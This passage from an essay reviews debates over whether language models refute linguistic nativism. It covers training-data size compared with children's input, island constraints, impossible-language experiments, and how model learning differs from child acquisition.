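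The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets a higher standard for refuting nativists. The argument concerns what people know about their language, and a model might produce the right questions without having learned the rule that people use. To show that the data are enough to learn that rule, researchers would have to look inside the model with classifiers and interventions. The demand is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, since linguists have inferred the human rule almost entirely from what people say and accept. If a nativist claims only that no unbiased learner could learn to prefer the right questions, a model's behaviour is enough to refute the claim.

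### The amount of data

The most common objection is that language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. Ziv and colleagues convert the training text of several models into years of childhood by assuming that children hear 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year. The encyclopedia gives a lower estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which would make the training text of every model equal to more years of childhood. The table counts each token as a word.

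| Model | Training text | Years at 30,000 words a day | Years at 2 to 7 million words a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on speech to children | 8.6 million tokens | 0.8 | 1–4 |
| Larger BabyLM model | 100 million tokens | 9 | 14–50 |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion tokens | 730 | 1,100–4,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion tokens | 820,000 | 1.3–4.5 million |

A success by Llama is therefore almost no evidence against the developmental argument. Small models are the relevant ones, and their results are mixed. In 2023 Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech to children and found that the networks did not learn the right rule for forming questions. But the BabyLM project has shown that models can learn some grammatical abilities without huge amounts of text.

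Word counts can exaggerate how much more language models receive than children do. Lampinen points out that one standard training collection contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. The repetitions added about 3.5 million words to the count, nearly a year of a child's experience, but a model could learn very little from them. He thinks that variety matters more than quantity, and that a child's experience is richer because it includes intonation, gestures and things to look at and handle. A text-only model lacks these, which makes its successes more impressive. But the extra information may not always help a child, who has to work out which parts of the scene matter.

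If children learn quickly because they have innate grammar, building some of it into a network should help. McCoy and his colleagues trained a network on many invented languages whose syllables followed the principles of a generative theory. It could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while an ordinary network needed 20,000. This is good evidence that the right bias can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, at least for syllables. For syntax, Futrell and Mahowald report that networks with built-in phrase structure learn somewhat more efficiently but are still far from matching children. Bowers and Mitchell, who defend innate grammar, agree that McCoy's later attempt to give language models such a bias did not make them much more efficient. Neither side has built a learner that acquires a whole language from the data a child gets.

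More data doesn't always help either. Ármannsson and colleagues tested models on a pattern of gender agreement within Icelandic noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others were below chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words. These were leading models of 2024, so current ones may do better, but the result is a reason for caution because most evidence that models learn grammar comes from English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that it would be very surprising if general learning methods worked for English but could not work for other languages, because children learn all of them at a similar pace.

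### Fillers, gaps and islands

Whether a model has succeeded can depend on how researchers measure success. The most detailed dispute about this concerns fillers and gaps. In "I know what the dog devoured yesterday", the filler "what" connects to a gap after "devoured". Linguists call a phrase an island if a filler outside it cannot connect to a gap inside it. An example is "the claim that humans need" in the unacceptable sentence "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" Nativists regard islands as strong evidence for innate constraints, because the restrictions do not obviously follow from meaning and children hardly ever hear them explained.

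Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2023), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, compared sentences with and without a filler and with and without a gap. In simplified form, their method measures how much the filler helps the gap:

filler effect = [log P(gap) − log P(no gap), after "what"] − [log P(gap) − log P(no gap), after "that"]

The effect should be positive in ordinary sentences and disappear inside islands. Wilcox and colleagues found this pattern for most of the islands they tested and concluded that a learner could acquire island constraints without innate knowledge of them.

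Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in 2024 with *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. They tested neural networks on parasitic gaps and on questions with a gap in both halves of a coordination, two of the constructions on which Johnsen later tested GPT-4. Networks trained on about as many words as a child hears did not learn these constructions. When Lan and colleagues added examples to the training text, one network improved considerably. They tentatively concluded that the network could learn the constructions but that ordinary text contains too little evidence about them, as nativists argue.

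Part of the disagreement is about what counts as passing. A stricter test than the filler effect requires the model to give the grammatical continuation the higher probability. Suppose that after "what" the log probabilities are −6 for a gap and −4 for no gap, and after "that" they are −9 and −3. The filler effect is then (−2) − (−6) = 4, so the filler makes a gap much more likely relative to no gap, but the model still gives the ungrammatical continuation the higher probability after "what". It has learned that fillers and gaps go together, but not well enough to rank the continuations correctly. Ziv and colleagues use the stricter test and call even this "extremely lenient", because a model can pass when the grammatical continuation is only slightly more probable.

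Ziv and colleagues also ask what a model's success would support. Most researchers who cite language models against nativism don't think that people are language models, so they must be using the models as stand-ins for some other theory, one with weaker linguistic biases than Chomsky's. Ziv and colleagues consider this method legitimate but complain that nobody has said what the other theory is. They test eight models, trained on 8.6 million to 9 trillion tokens, and conclude that current models don't support it.

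That conclusion is fair for the constructions they examined, but the failure of several networks shows only that those networks are not good enough. A better one might succeed, and a single learner without innate grammar that succeeded on a child's data would refute premise 3.

Lidz and Howitt think the dispute has concentrated too much on questions. The islands that restrict questions also restrict clefts ("It is syntax that ..."), comparisons and sentences such as "Syntax is easy to ignore", and linguists explain this by proposing that all of them share a structure. In 2024 Howitt and colleagues trained a model further on acceptable clefts. It learned the island restrictions on clefts but became less sensitive to islands in sentences of the "easy to ignore" type. A learner that represented the constructions as sharing a structure should have improved on both.

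The interventions by Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models do share some mechanism across seven such constructions. Lidz and Howitt object that those constructions look very similar on the surface, and the experiment's controls don't fully answer this objection. Howitt's result and Boguraev's are compatible if models share part of the mechanism across constructions and learn the rest separately for each one.

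### Impossible languages

Linguists have described languages that people supposedly could not acquire naturally, for example because their rules depend on counting words. Chomsky and others argue that language models learn these languages as easily as real ones and are therefore uninformative about people.

In 2024 Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this by training models with GPT-2's architecture on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words of each sentence by a fixed procedure, and another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. The models learned real English faster than any of the altered versions.

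Bowers and Mitchell are not surprised that a few altered versions of English were hard for language models to learn, because any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. The hardest version shuffled the words randomly, so there was no word order to learn. Another difficult version used a different shuffle for each sentence length, so models in effect had to learn many languages at once. Several other versions were almost as easy as English, and later studies found that models do well at learning English written backwards.

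A random shuffle is a poor test, and backwards English is not a very good one either. Reversing a sentence keeps its phrases together and leaves the same distance between related words, so it preserves much of what makes English learnable. The most informative cases are languages that are as orderly as English but break a specific rule that all human languages follow.

It is also unclear whether people meet the standard that critics set for models. In their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which Musso and colleagues taught people real rules of Italian and invented rules based on word positions. People learned both to a similar accuracy and at a similar rate. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite conclusion, because a language network that includes Broca's area responded differently to the two kinds of rule. If both descriptions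 are correct, people behaved similarly with the two kinds of rule but processed them differently, which a comparison of learning speeds would have missed.

A preference for human languages would also be a problem for anyone who uses models as existence proofs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, the more closely a model's preferences match people's, the more reason there is to suspect that its architecture contains the bias that nativists attribute to children. Attention, for instance, was designed to connect distant words. To answer this objection, they would need to show that the preference comes from something more general than such a bias.

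Futrell and Mahowald's best candidate is a bias towards patterns in which words that predict each other are close together. In "big brown box", for example, "brown" is next to "box" because boxes are often brown. Human languages are full of such patterns, and models seem to favour them because they learn by predicting the next word. Heinz and Rawski reply that such biases depend on the architecture and the task, so they are no more general than the ones they replace. But a preference for nearby information could help a learner with music or the weather as well as grammar, which is what psychologists usually mean by a general bias.

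Kallini and Potts also suggest using cases where a model learns an impossible language too easily. Researchers can change the model's design, perhaps by limiting its nearly perfect memory for earlier words, and see whether its preferences become more human. They could then learn which limits matter, provided they can identify what each change corresponds to in a person.

### Children who go beyond what they hear

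A model that learns differently from a child can still serve as an existence proof, but it can't be used to explain how children learn. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman list several differences between children and models. Children's early words are mostly names for concrete things, while a model's early output is mostly "the", full stops and commas. Children communicate with single words before they combine them, whereas models produce complex grammatical sentences long before sensible ones. People become worse at learning grammar after about puberty, but a model that has learned one language learns a second faster.

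Bunzeck and colleagues give an example from Finnish and Polish. Children hear "you" forms of verbs more often than "I" forms, but they produce the "I" forms earlier and more accurately, presumably because they want to talk about themselves. A computer model trained on similar input learned the "you" forms first. Frequency alone therefore doesn't explain what children learn first, even on a usage-based account.

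Invented sign languages are a harder problem. A language model learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text, while the children who invented these languages produced regularities that their input lacked. Researchers could test this directly by training models on inconsistent or impoverished language and checking whether the models make it more regular, as children do. Wilcox and Newport say that models often do not.

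Futrell and Mahowald accept most of these differences but object to treating them as permanent, a mistake they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". Models that learn from sound and pictures, or from pursuing goals in conversation, may behave more like children. That is a reasonable hope, but Bunzeck and colleagues report that most attempts so far to train small models through interaction have made their grammar worse.

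### Which theory the models support

Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models strengthens usage-based theories, in which categories have fuzzy edges and emerge from use. For example, researchers found that BERT represents the subjects of passive sentences as less typical subjects than those of active ones. Bunzeck and colleagues, who favour usage-based theories, do not accept this support. In their view, language use is a way of acting among other people, and a model trained on text does not take part in it.

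McCoy argues that a network can also embody a generative theory, as his syllable experiment showed. Ordinary models might have acquired similar structure from their architecture or from highly structured text such as computer code. If so, their success would be evidence for formal structure as much as for usage. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and say it would be a "striking victory" for generative linguistics if a learner with little bias arrived at the structures linguists had proposed. For now, they think a researcher who built neural networks in the 1980s has more right to feel vindicated than a generative linguist.

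Some critics rule out McCoy's possibility from the start. Bolhuis and colleagues contrast language models, which calculate probabilities for strings of words, with the human mind, which builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman". Children also receive language as a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A system can use hierarchical structure to calculate the probabilities of strings, as some probabilistic grammars do. Neither side can settle whether language models do this without looking inside them.

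Findings about language models may not tell us about people. Futrell and Mahowald expect brains and models to arrive at similar solutions, because hard problems have few solutions. Wilcox and Newport doubt that the problem is the same when a person learns from 100 million words and a model from 30 trillion. Another commentator, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything ever published, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphins, which hunt by echolocation, could still learn a lot about hunting by studying sharks, which can sense electric fields. But the dolphins would be learning how hunting can be done, and they would have to study dolphins to find out how they do it themselves.
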